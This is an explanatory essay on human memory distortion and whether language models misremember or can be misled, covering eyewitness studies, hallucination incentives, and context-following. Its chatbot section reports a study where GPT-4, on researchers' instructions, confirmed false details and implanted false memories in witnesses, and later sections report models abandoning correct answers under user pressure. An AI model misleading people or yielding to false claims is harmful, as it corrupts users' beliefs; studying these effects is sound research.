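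People who fall for the word lists are not much more likely than others to fall for misleading questions. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people watched a man handle household objects, such as a can of Coke, and later received false details, for example that the can was a Pepsi. Those who accepted the false details were not especially likely to make errors on word lists, and other researchers have found only minimal relationships between the two. So although the word lists are good evidence that memory adds things on its own, they don't help much in predicting how a particular witness will respond to a police officer's suggestion.

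### Filling in, and losing track of the source

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in the first half of the twentieth century that people reconstruct memories, keeping the gist of an event and filling in the rest from what they know about similar events. Someone who remembers that the cars smashed will add broken glass, and someone who remembers a list of words related to "window" may add the word "window" itself. This explains why false memories tend to be plausible, but not why someone who reads "yield sign" would remember that instead of a stop sign, since both fit the scene equally well.

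Source monitoring means judging where a remembered item came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay developed the idea that memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to infer it from cues such as how vivid or detailed the memory is. A witness who read about a yield sign in the questionnaire may remember the sign but think it was in the slides. Someone who thought of "window" while studying the list may later mistake that thought for a word on the page.

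According to Loftus and colleagues' 2025 review, people who met the same false detail three times in questions about a filmed burglary accepted it more often than people who met it once. Acceptance was higher still when the repetitions came in different forms, such as text and speech, which make a detail harder to trace to any one source.

Both accounts can apply to the same error, and under either one the original memory may still exist. In the 1970s, Loftus and others had leaned towards the view that new information replaces the old. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this view "bothered people" because textbooks taught that stored memories are permanent.

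### The modified test

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made the sharpest objection in 1985. According to *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony* (Tversky and Tuchin, 1989), they argued that distorted reports need not mean a weaker memory of the event. Misled people could do worse on the usual test even if their memory of the event was unimpaired.

The road-sign results could arise even if the misleading question erased no one's memory. Suppose that 8 of the 30 people in the neutral group remembered the sign and the other 22 guessed. Half of the guesses would be right, giving 8 + 11 = 19 correct answers. Now suppose that 8 people in the misled group also remembered the sign. Of the other 22, 12 chose the wrong sign because they remembered reading about it, and 10 guessed, giving 8 + 5 = 13 correct answers. Both totals match the experiment exactly, yet the 12 people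 whose answers were changed by the misleading question had no memory of the sign to lose.

Other numbers would also fit, but these show that the 6 lost answers don't prove that memories were altered. The debriefing doesn't prove it either, because someone who has forgotten the stop sign and read about a yield sign will sincerely say that it was a yield sign.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's remedy was to take the misleading answer off the test:

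1. Everyone sees an event that includes, say, a hammer.
2. Some people then read an account that calls it a screwdriver. The others read an account that does not say which tool it was.
3. The usual test offers a choice between the hammer and the screwdriver. The modified test offers the hammer and a wrench, which nobody has seen or read about.

If reading about the screwdriver destroys the memory of the hammer, misled people will have to guess between hammer and wrench and will do worse than people who weren't misled. If the memory is intact, both groups will do equally well, because the screwdriver isn't one of the choices. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the groups.

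Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The fate of memory* that the idea was plausible but that the test might be too insensitive to detect a real loss. The same arithmetic supports this. If 8 people in 30 remember the hammer and the rest guess, 19 will be right. If the misleading account erases half of those memories, 4 people remember, 26 guess, and 17 are right. The difference is two correct answers in thirty, which would be easy to miss in a small experiment.

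The modified test does refute the assumption that the fall in accuracy on the usual test measures damage to memory. Most of that fall could come from people who did not remember the detail and accepted what they were told. That fits another of the 1978 experiments, in which people filled in a diagram of the scene soon after seeing the slides. Only 45% indicated the correct sign, although more did when the diagram included a car near the intersection to draw attention to it.

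Studies of warnings also suggest that the original memory survives, though less clearly. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of many studies, which found that telling people afterward that they had received misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half. The results ranged from no benefit to complete recovery. If the suggestion had erased the original memory, a warning could not bring it back. But on a two-choice test, someone who learns that "yield sign" was misinformation can get the right answer by elimination, without remembering what they saw.

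Which account is right may not matter much to a court, since a witness who sincerely reports a screwdriver misleads the jury either way, but it matters to anyone hoping to recover a memory of the hammer with better questions. The dispute hardly applies to the broken glass, because the film showed none and so viewers had no earlier memory for the suggestion to replace.

### Lost in the mall

Creating a memory of an entire event is a much bigger change than altering a detail. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to do this with 24 people. The researchers told each person that, according to a parent or older sibling, they had been lost in a shopping mall at about age five and found by an older woman. The relatives had said that this never happened. Over two sessions, the researchers strongly encouraged people to remember what they could, and judged that a quarter of them came to remember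 the event fully or in part.

A team led by the psychologist Gillian Murphy repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people and reported false memories in 35% of them. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin dispute that figure in *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (Scientific American, 2025). When Murphy's team asked the participants, only 14% said they had a memory of the event. The team also published transcripts of what participants said, so Andrews and Brewin could check what the memories contained.

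Andrews and Brewin divided the story into six elements: being about five, being lost for some time, crying, being found by an older woman, being reunited with the family, and the particular shopping centre. Nobody remembered all six. People whom Murphy's team had classified as having a full false memory recalled fewer than three on average, and those with a "partial" one recalled about one. A fifth of the full memories and 60% of the partial ones did not explicitly include being lost. Half of the people with a supposed false memory had really been lost or had a similar experience, and they clearly distinguished this from the story they had been told. Andrews and Brewin concluded that 5 people could reasonably be said to have a false memory, compared with the 43 counted by Murphy's team.

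| Count | What counted as a false memory | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Loftus and Pickrell, 1995 | Researchers judged that the person remembered the event fully or in part | 25% of 24 |
| Murphy's team, 2023 | The same | 35% of 123 |
| Murphy's participants | The person claimed to have a memory of the event | 14% of 123 |
| Andrews and Brewin | The transcript could reasonably support the claim | 4% of 123 |

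In a 2017 analysis, Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one coding scheme to eight published studies with 423 participants and found false memories in 30.4% of cases. This is the usual estimate for implanted memories in general, and Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, call it the most valid so far. In another 23% of cases, people accepted to some degree that the suggested event had happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, people were asked to imagine the event, and no photograph was shown.

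Different coding schemes can produce very different rates of false memory from the same data, and using one scheme removes that problem. In a 2015 study, researchers reported that 70% of participants had formed a false memory of committing a crime as teenagers. When others recoded the data, they classified 26% of participants as having false memories and 43% as having false beliefs, meaning that these people accepted that they had committed the crime but did not remember it. But a common scheme does not settle what should count as remembering, which Andrews and Brewin dispute.

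Their critics reply that they set too strict a standard for a false memory. Loftus and colleagues summarise two such replies from 2025, one by Kimberley Wade and others and one by Murphy and Ciara Greene. Both argue that if memory is reconstruction, people will naturally build false memories out of real fragments, so real details in a report do not make the memory true. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a false memory must be false in every part, but a weaker one for the cases in the transcripts where people kept their real experience apart from the suggested one or never mentioned being lost.

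The defenders' better evidence comes from other methods. In one experiment, 16% of participants remembered shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland after seeing a doctored flyer. This cannot have happened, because Bugs Bunny is not a Disney character, although some of them may well have shaken hands with Mickey Mouse. In a 2022 study, people first said which childhood events they had not experienced. They were later given a list of events they had supposedly experienced, which included one they had denied, losing their swimming trunks. Between 9% and 30% then falsely remembered it. The study did not rely on relatives' accounts, so a relative's bad memory cannot explain the result.

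Some people can probably be led to remember a minor childhood event that did not happen. The share ranges from 4% to 35%, depending mostly on how much a person has to say before researchers count it as a memory. The 14% who said they had a memory of the event seems closer to what people usually mean by the word, though people can misjudge this too. Producing these memories took a trusted relative's supposed testimony and repeated encouragement, which is more than "easily" suggests.

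### How sure is the witness?

Jurors naturally look to a witness's confidence, and in the road-sign experiments confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. People rated their answers from 1 (sure) to 3 (a guess), and averaged 1.92 when they were right and 2.18 when they were wrong. But when the misleading question came shortly before the test, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Being told anything about the sign, true or false, made them more confident.

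In 2017 the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that a witness's confidence is informative when police record it at the first identification and run the procedure properly, for instance with an officer who does not know which person is the suspect. Confidence that a witness expresses later, perhaps after hearing that someone else picked the same man, is not a safe guide. Their argument corrects the common exaggeration that eyewitness confidence is worthless, but it concerns recognising a culprit and may not apply in the same way to details such as road signs.

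### A chatbot as the interviewer

Chan and colleagues, whose team included Loftus, tested whether a chatbot could distort witnesses' memories. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group had no interview. Another completed a written survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The remaining two groups got the same questions from what they were told was an AI police chatbot. One chatbot only asked the questions. The other used GPT-4, a language model, to comment on each answer.

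The researchers had told GPT-4 what sort of comment to make. If a person accepted a false detail, it was to call the answer consistent with the evidence, often with some elaboration. If a person rejected the detail, it was to say that this did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. One participant wrote that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. (None of the robbers had a tattoo.)

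All participants then rated 25 statements about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and did so again a week later. Any rating on the "yes" side for one of the five false details counted as a false memory.

| Group | False details accepted the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
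| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The GPT-4 chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as no interview and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The difference between the other chatbot and the survey was not statistically reliable. The feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than talking to a machine. Earlier studies had found that human interviewers also strengthen a witness's mistakes by confirming them. Chan and colleagues did not test a human interviewer who gave the same feedback, so they could not tell whether a chatbot is worse than a detective who asks leading questions. GPT-4 misled witnesses because the researchers had instructed it to.

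The 36.4% figure is an average over five false details, of which the average person in that group accepted 1.82. The paper does not report how many people accepted at least one. People often misread this average as a share of people. Flam's Bloomberg column, *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, reports that about a third of the misled participants recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car, and the paper itself says in places that 36.4% of *users* were misled.

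The effect also shrank relative to the control group, which had no interview. On the first day, the GPT-4 group accepted 25.6 percentage points more of the false details than the control group did. After a week the gap was 16.4 points, because the control group was making more mistakes. They may have picked up some of the false details from the first day's test, which asked about those details.

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the GPT-4 chatbot as without an interview (1.02 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the average of 0.475 must include zeros for cases with no false memory. Part of the difference therefore reflects how many false memories people had rather than how sure they were of each one.

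Overlapping teams ran two follow-up studies. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested 180 people with chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation, and again found more false memories. This setup is closer to what a malicious chatbot might do, because it does not depend on a police interview. In the other study, people looked at images and later saw versions that AI had edited, for instance to make an unsmiling woman smile. According to the MIT Media Lab, the strongest effect came from turning the edited images into AI-generated videos, which led to 2.05 times as many false recollections as showing the original images again.

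### What "malleable" can mean

This evidence supports the claim that misleading information can change what a minority of people say about particular details, especially details they barely noticed or have begun to forget. In the experiments with a neutral comparison group, misled people gave 8 to 26 more wrong answers per hundred on the day of the event or a week after it. Some studies report higher figures. In a 2005 study, people remembered false details about a theft as part of the original event 47% of the time.

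Hardly anyone is immune to misinformation. Loftus and colleagues describe people with exceptionally accurate memories of their own lives who accepted misinformation as often as anyone else, and military personnel who accepted it after a harsh practice interrogation. Susceptibility does vary in degree, tending to be higher in children and older adults than in young adults, and somewhat lower in people who do well on intelligence tests.

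The evidence does not show that most of what a witness says is wrong. Experimenters choose in advance details that are easy to get wrong, and they give everyone in the misled group false information. Outside the laboratory, how often witnesses go wrong depends on how often someone tells them something false. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues that this does not happen very often, because people mostly tell the truth. If so, a memory that absorbs what others say will usually become more accurate. His argument resembles the case for a visual system that expects slow motion, since both habits are useful on average but fail in special conditions. A suggestive police interview is one of those conditions for memory, because the interviewer's guess about what happened may be wrong even if the interviewer is honest.

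A mistake about one detail is also weak evidence that the others are wrong. *Re-evaluating the Credibility of Eyewitness Testimony* (2018) cites experiments in which mock jurors trusted a witness less after learning of a trivial error. This is unfair if the error came from a leading question, because the witness may remember the rest accurately. The chatbot study offers some support, since its interviews made no reliable difference to people's confidence in their true memories of the robbery. On the first day, that confidence averaged between 2.14 and 2.28 out of 3 in all four groups.

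## Do language models misremember as people do?

People can misremember without being misled, as when they recall "window" from a list that didn't include it. Language models also make false statements without being misled. How similar the two errors are depends mostly on where the model holds the information. Its context contains every word of the current conversation, and most models tested on word lists rarely make the human mistake. Models retain what they learned in training less reliably. They lose details and substitute plausible ones, which resembles human memory, but the evidence for a common cause is indirect.

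### Three places to hold information

Psychologists divide memory into encoding (turning an experience into a memory), storage and retrieval, and errors can arise at each stage. A witness may barely notice a road sign, forget it, or recall a different one. Language models draw on their weights and their context rather than on a single memory that passes through these stages. In some products, the system also saves notes to files during one conversation and searches them in a later one.

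| Place | How information gets in | How it comes out | Where the comparison with human memory breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts them slightly, text after text | The network generates an answer | They hold no diary of when or where the model met a fact, and conversations do not change them |
| Context | The text goes in whole | The network can draw on all of it at every step | Nothing fades with time, but all of it is gone when the conversation ends |
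| Saved notes | The system writes them, often as summaries | A search copies some of them into the context | Reading a note does not alter it |

Few people can say when they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and a model's weights are more like this kind of general knowledge than like the memory for events that eyewitness research studies. The context is more like a page that can be reread, and people who could reread the word list during the test would hardly ever falsely report "window". Of the three, writing a summary for the saved notes is perhaps the closest to human encoding, because it keeps the gist and drops details.

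### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three separate attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

"Confabulation" seems a better word than "hallucination" for the three birthdays. In neurology, it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive anyone. The model similarly lacked a piece of information and produced a fluent substitute. "Hallucination" normally means perceiving something that is not there, which the model did not do. Kalai and colleagues use the word but say that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience.

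Healthy people do something similar. In 1973 John Dean, who had been President Nixon's lawyer, described his conversations with Nixon to the Senate committee investigating Watergate, in great detail and apparently in good faith. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with tapes of two of those conversations, which had since become public. Dean had misremembered much of what was said, especially at the earlier meeting, and had exaggerated his own role. But he was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Neisser concluded that Dean had remembered what many conversations had in common and attached it to particular ones.

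Dean's case supports the claim that fluent, detailed and sincere falsehoods are a normal product of memory. But his false details expressed something true about the events, whereas the three birthday dates reflect only the fact that people have birthdays.

"Confabulation" has problems too. It suggests someone who sincerely believes the story, and a fluent sentence is no evidence that a model believes anything. It also suggests a patient who cannot help making things up, whereas companies decide how to train and test their models. Some researchers also use the word more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or contradict each other when someone repeats the question. This definition includes the birthdays but excludes a popular misconception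 that a model repeats every time because it was common in the training text.

A researcher can test a language model for confabulation by asking it the same question three times from exactly the same starting point. This test has no human equivalent because a person remembers having answered before.

### Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. They prove that a model trained on error-free text will generally still make errors.

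The proof uses the model as a judge of other statements. Half of the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are random false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

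The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces the statements the judge accepts with how often they occur in real text. Pretraining rewards a close match, so δ is usually small.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is zero, the version of the theorem for questions implies that the model gives a false birthday at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19%, of the time. A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, so it seldom misspells a word. Since birthdays follow no pattern, it can judge only those in its training data.

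Another result estimates the minimum rate of such errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If many facts appear only once in the text, it probably omits many others.

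Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and those capitals appear often in text. But models often invent books and articles, even though real publications also tend to appear many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that neural networks may just be worse than databases at storing titles. If so, a model's weights can lose facts even when the training text repeated them.

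The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it is badly calibrated as measured by δ. Later stages of training could make a model more like that program, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine score answers this way. If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to build a model that abstains.

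OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

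The incentive is real, but how much hallucination it causes is less certain. To find out, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often they hallucinate.

### Freedom not to answer

Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. The analogy explains the incentive well, but bluffing differs from misremembering because students who bluff know that they do not have the answer, while someone with a false memory thinks they do. Models are hard to place in either group. Their 2025 paper cites research showing that activity inside a network helps predict whether its answer is right, so a confident answer can leave out information about uncertainty that the network contains. This is a little like bluffing, but it does not show that the model is aware of anything.

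In the 1990s the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith found that people answered memory questions more accurately when they could skip some than when they had to answer every one. A heavier penalty for errors made people more accurate still, though they also held back more correct answers. On this view, accuracy depends partly on how well people judge their own memories and how heavily errors are penalized, as well as on what they have stored.

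Kalai and colleagues propose giving models the same choice by stating the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. On average, an answer with a 75% chance of being right earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as "I don't know", and a less certain answer loses points.

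They tried this in their 2026 paper with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The table gives average scores per question, with one point deducted for each error. For the last column, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed.

| Model | Not told how errors count | Told | Told, with two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
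| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when the instructions explained the scoring, and they abstained more as the stakes rose. In that respect they behaved like Koriat and Goldsmith's participants, but they did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero unless it compared two answers, so it would have done better by always answering "I don't know". The incentive to guess therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the models kept guessing when the instructions made it a losing strategy. Training may have made them prone to guess, or they may estimate their own accuracy poorly.

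Comparing two answers lowered the models' accuracy, the usual standard for judging them. When the models weren't told how errors would be counted, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%, though both made fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave the comparison out.

### The word lists again

The birthday errors come from the weights, but researchers who have given models the psychologists' memory tests put into the context the material the models had to remember.

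de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models. The first message of each conversation contained twelve lists of related words. The next 168 messages each asked whether a certain word had been on any of the lists. The researchers used 30 differently worded or formatted versions of the prompt and did not let the models reason before answering. In the table, the number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights, and a "missing theme word" is a word like "window" that fits a list but was not on it.

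| | Missing theme words correctly rejected | Other unlisted words correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, 9 | 79.8% | 100% |
| Gemma2, 27 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3.1, 8 | 93.2% | 100% |
| Llama3.1, 70 | 98.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2, 7 | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2, 72 | 100% | 100% |
| People | 30% | not given |

The three larger models almost never made the human error of accepting an unlisted word that fits the list's theme. The small Gemma model did show something like it, accepting a fifth of these theme words but rejecting all the other unlisted words. The small Qwen model was equally bad at rejecting both kinds of word, so the relation between the words did not cause its mistakes.

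de Langis and colleagues suggest that language models encode information much more reliably than human short-term memory does. They did not test this, but another of their results fits it. The models could repeat a series of 50 digits almost perfectly, and people manage about seven.

People fall back on the gist, as Bartlett described, when they have forgotten the exact words. The models took the test with the lists still in their context, so there were no forgotten words for the gist to replace. The test was therefore unequal, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they call the comparison with people "inherently flawed" in the case of memory.

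Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words on eight themes and then a recognition test. The model recognised every studied word on the test, even after solving arithmetic problems, a delay psychologists use to let human memories fade. It also wrongly identified 11.4% of the theme words missing from the list as studied, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. The researchers call this highly consistent with the human effect.

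The effect is consistent in direction but small. GPT-4.1 falsely recognised words related to a list about six percentage points more often than unrelated words, while people in the study that supplied the lists for de Langis and colleagues falsely recognised 70% of the theme words. Two smaller models that Cao and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every theme word. Across the two studies, some models made the error occasionally and most avoided it almost completely.

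### Familiar parts in the wrong combination

An exact record does not prevent every memory error. Cao and colleagues found a much larger effect when they tested whether GPT-4.1 remembered which things it had read about *together*.

The researchers gave the model statements that placed made-up objects in made-up locations, such as "A is in X" and "B is in Y." They then asked about true pairs ("Is A in X?") and recombined ones ("Is A in Y?"). They varied the *fan*, the number of statements in which each object or place appeared, from 1 to 20. Each of the five runs used new names and had 980 statements and 1,960 questions in one long conversation.

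GPT-4.1 accepted 97.0% of true pairs at a fan of 1 and 98.8% at a fan of 20, so it had not lost the facts. But the share of recombined pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% at a fan of 1 to 52.5% at a fan of 20. False acceptances also increased as the conversation grew longer, from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280.

People make this mistake too. In a 1983 experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, while recognition of true facts did not fall consistently. In another, from 1977, false acceptances rose from 3% at a fan of 1 to 7% at a fan of 2, and recognition of true facts fell from 98% to 90%. The lower human figures do not mean that people are better at this task, because the participants did not have to learn 980 statements about nonsense names.

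To look for a cause, the researchers measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes":

*a* = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

A positive *a* means that "yes" is more likely. For recombined pairs, the average *a* rose from about −4.7 at a fan of 1 to 0 at a fan of 20, so the model accepted about half of them there. For true pairs, it also rose, from about 6.6 to 8.3.

ACT-R, a theory of human memory, predicts instead that evidence for true pairs should go down as an object gains more facts. In this theory, a cue has a limited strength, which falls by the logarithm of its fan (the number of facts linked to it), so each new fact about an object weakens the link to all the others. Global matching theories fit better. In these theories, how familiar a question feels depends on its similarity to each item in memory, added together.

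Suppose that a full match with a stored statement adds 1 to familiarity, and a half match, where only the object or only the place is the same, adds 0.02. At a fan of 1, a true pair scores 1, while a recombined pair has two half matches and scores 0.04. At a fan of 20, a true pair has one full match and 38 half matches and scores 1.76, while a recombined pair has 40 half matches and scores 0.80. If the model answers "yes" to any pair scoring above about 0.8, it will still accept true pairs but will begin to accept recombined ones too.

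This sum captures the main pattern but not all of it. In the model, false acceptances hardly changed between a fan of 1 and a fan of 2, and the gap between true and recombined pairs narrowed from about 11.3 to 8.3. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to their data, and they say that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism.

Still, this is a better parallel with human memory than the word lists, because errors vary with the same factor in people and in the model. It also means that a model can answer wrongly even when given the right documents. In a long file that mentions the same people and places many times, for example, a model might attach a true detail to the wrong person.

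### When the brain is the generative model

The strongest case for a common mechanism comes from research on the brain. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (2024), Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess simulate human memory with two kinds of neural network. One represents the hippocampus, a part of the brain that can record an event after a single exposure. It replays its memories to a generative network, which learns to reconstruct them from patterns that many events share. As the generative network takes over, memory becomes more abstract and more useful in new situations, but also more prone to distortion towards the gist. The same network can produce imagined scenes, so remembering and imagining use one mechanism in the model.

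*Optimal forgetting* gives a reason for a memory to work this way. Storage is limited, so it is best to keep the most informative features of an experience and discard the rest. At recall, a generative model fills in likely values for whatever is missing.

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* also applies the theory to text. A simulated hippocampus stores 500 short stories in compressed form, and a generative network trains on reconstructions of them. With training, the network's versions become closer to the stored stories, but some distortions remain.

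These simulations resemble language models in mechanism as well as output. Spens and Burgess model the hippocampus as a modern Hopfield network, which can complete a stored pattern from part of it. Cao and colleagues note that attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on its context, is mathematically equivalent to one step of such a network. In this comparison, the context corresponds to the hippocampus and the weights correspond to the generative network. That would fit the evidence fairly well, since models rarely misreport which words are in their context but often invent facts they would have to get from their weights. An invented birthday could then be a likely date filled in for one that was lost or missing.

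But the simulations are models of people. They show that a generative network *can* produce distortions like ours, not that language models hallucinate for this reason. A language model also lacks the replay that connects the two parts of the theory, because nothing replays its conversations into its weights. Its weights come from other people's documents, most of which it learns from without first storing them as events. Distortion towards the gist can explain why someone remembers broken glass after a crash, but not why a model gets a birthday wrong, because there is no typical birthday for a memory to drift towards.

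Researchers could test the idea by training a language model on invented stories, each with one untypical detail, such as a restaurant where people pay before they order. They would vary how often each story appeared and later ask about the detail without showing the text. If models and people share the mechanism, most wrong answers should give the typical detail, and errors should become rarer the more often a story appeared. A model that is only guessing might also give the typical detail, so the test would have to let it answer "I don't know" and give it a reason to do so.

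## Is misleading a language model like misleading a witness?

A false sentence can change a language model's answer much as it can change a witness's, but it usually leaves the model's learned knowledge unchanged. Someone who asks again in a new conversation will often get the right answer, whereas a witness cannot start over. The analogy is closer when a system saves the falsehood in notes it uses later, or when a developer trains the model on it.

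### The steps compared

In the machine version of the road-sign experiments, a researcher asks the model a question it answers correctly, such as what the capital of Australia is. The researcher then puts a false statement about the capital into the context and asks again.

| Step | Witness | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original information | One look at an event | Many texts in training, which shaped the weights |
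| False detail | A question or someone else's account | A statement in the context |
| Where the false detail goes | Into the same memory as the event | It stays in the context, and the weights do not change |
| Test question | "What did you see?" | Usually "What is true?" |

A witness asked "What did you see?" should answer only from memory of the event, so an answer taken from the questionnaire is a mistake. But the question "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't specify whether a language model should answer from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training.

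### When is it right to follow the text?

A language model can learn about events after its training only from its context. If a user pastes in this morning's announcement of a new chief executive, a model that kept to the answer it learned in training would be wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) therefore separates tasks that call for the supplied passage from tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. Adding an explanation to a passage made models rely on the passage more. This helps when the task is about the passage, but it led models away from the right answer when the task called for their own knowledge.

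Language models strongly tend to follow the text on MisBench, a large test of how they respond to false passages. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took questions that each model answered correctly without help, then showed it one false passage and asked again as multiple choice. Every model kept its learned answer less than 20% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models, with four out of five following a single passage in 94% to 100% of cases.

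These figures are weak evidence that models are gullible. A passage followed by a multiple-choice question looks like a reading test, and many people would also answer from the passage. When Peng and colleagues supplied a true passage alongside the false one, models generally favoured the one that agreed with what they had learned, so the false passage had not removed the learned answer.

Models could also do better when asked to judge the passage itself. GPT-4o identified 91% of simple factual falsehoods as misinformation when it knew the fact in question, but also 88% when it did not, so it must have relied partly on other cues. The score covers only false passages, so a model that tended to call everything misinformation would do well.

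Deference cannot explain every case in which a model changes its answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study in which adding a passage, relevant or not, made six models disregard their learned answer in over 60% of cases. A model has no reason to defer to a text about medieval poetry when asked who directed *The Dark Knight*.

### Giving in to the user

False information can also come from the user, who may insist that a correct answer is wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer or endorses the user's position under such pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and the user then pushed a particular answer three times.

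| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a well-established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

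The kind of question mattered far more than the user's tactics. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, and adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal succeeded slightly less often. Questions about personal choices have no correct answer, so the figure for them is not an error rate.

On the hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. Many misled witnesses may likewise have had no memory of the true detail. But a model can sometimes work out the answer, while a witness who did not notice the road sign cannot deduce what it was. For the two models tested with maximum reasoning, the rates of giving in on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

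The low rate for facts does not hold for every model or test. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false counter-claims reversed 13% to 27.5% of correct judgments, depending on the model. Rates were higher in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that take images as well as text. A plain false statement changed their answers 57.91% of the time on average, compared with 45.11% for an appeal to authority.

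### Asking again in a fresh conversation

McCloskey and Zaragoza had to test indirectly whether misinformation destroys a witness's original memory. We already know that misinformation in an ordinary conversation doesn't erase what a language model has learned, because the conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The open question is how easily a user can get the learned answer back.

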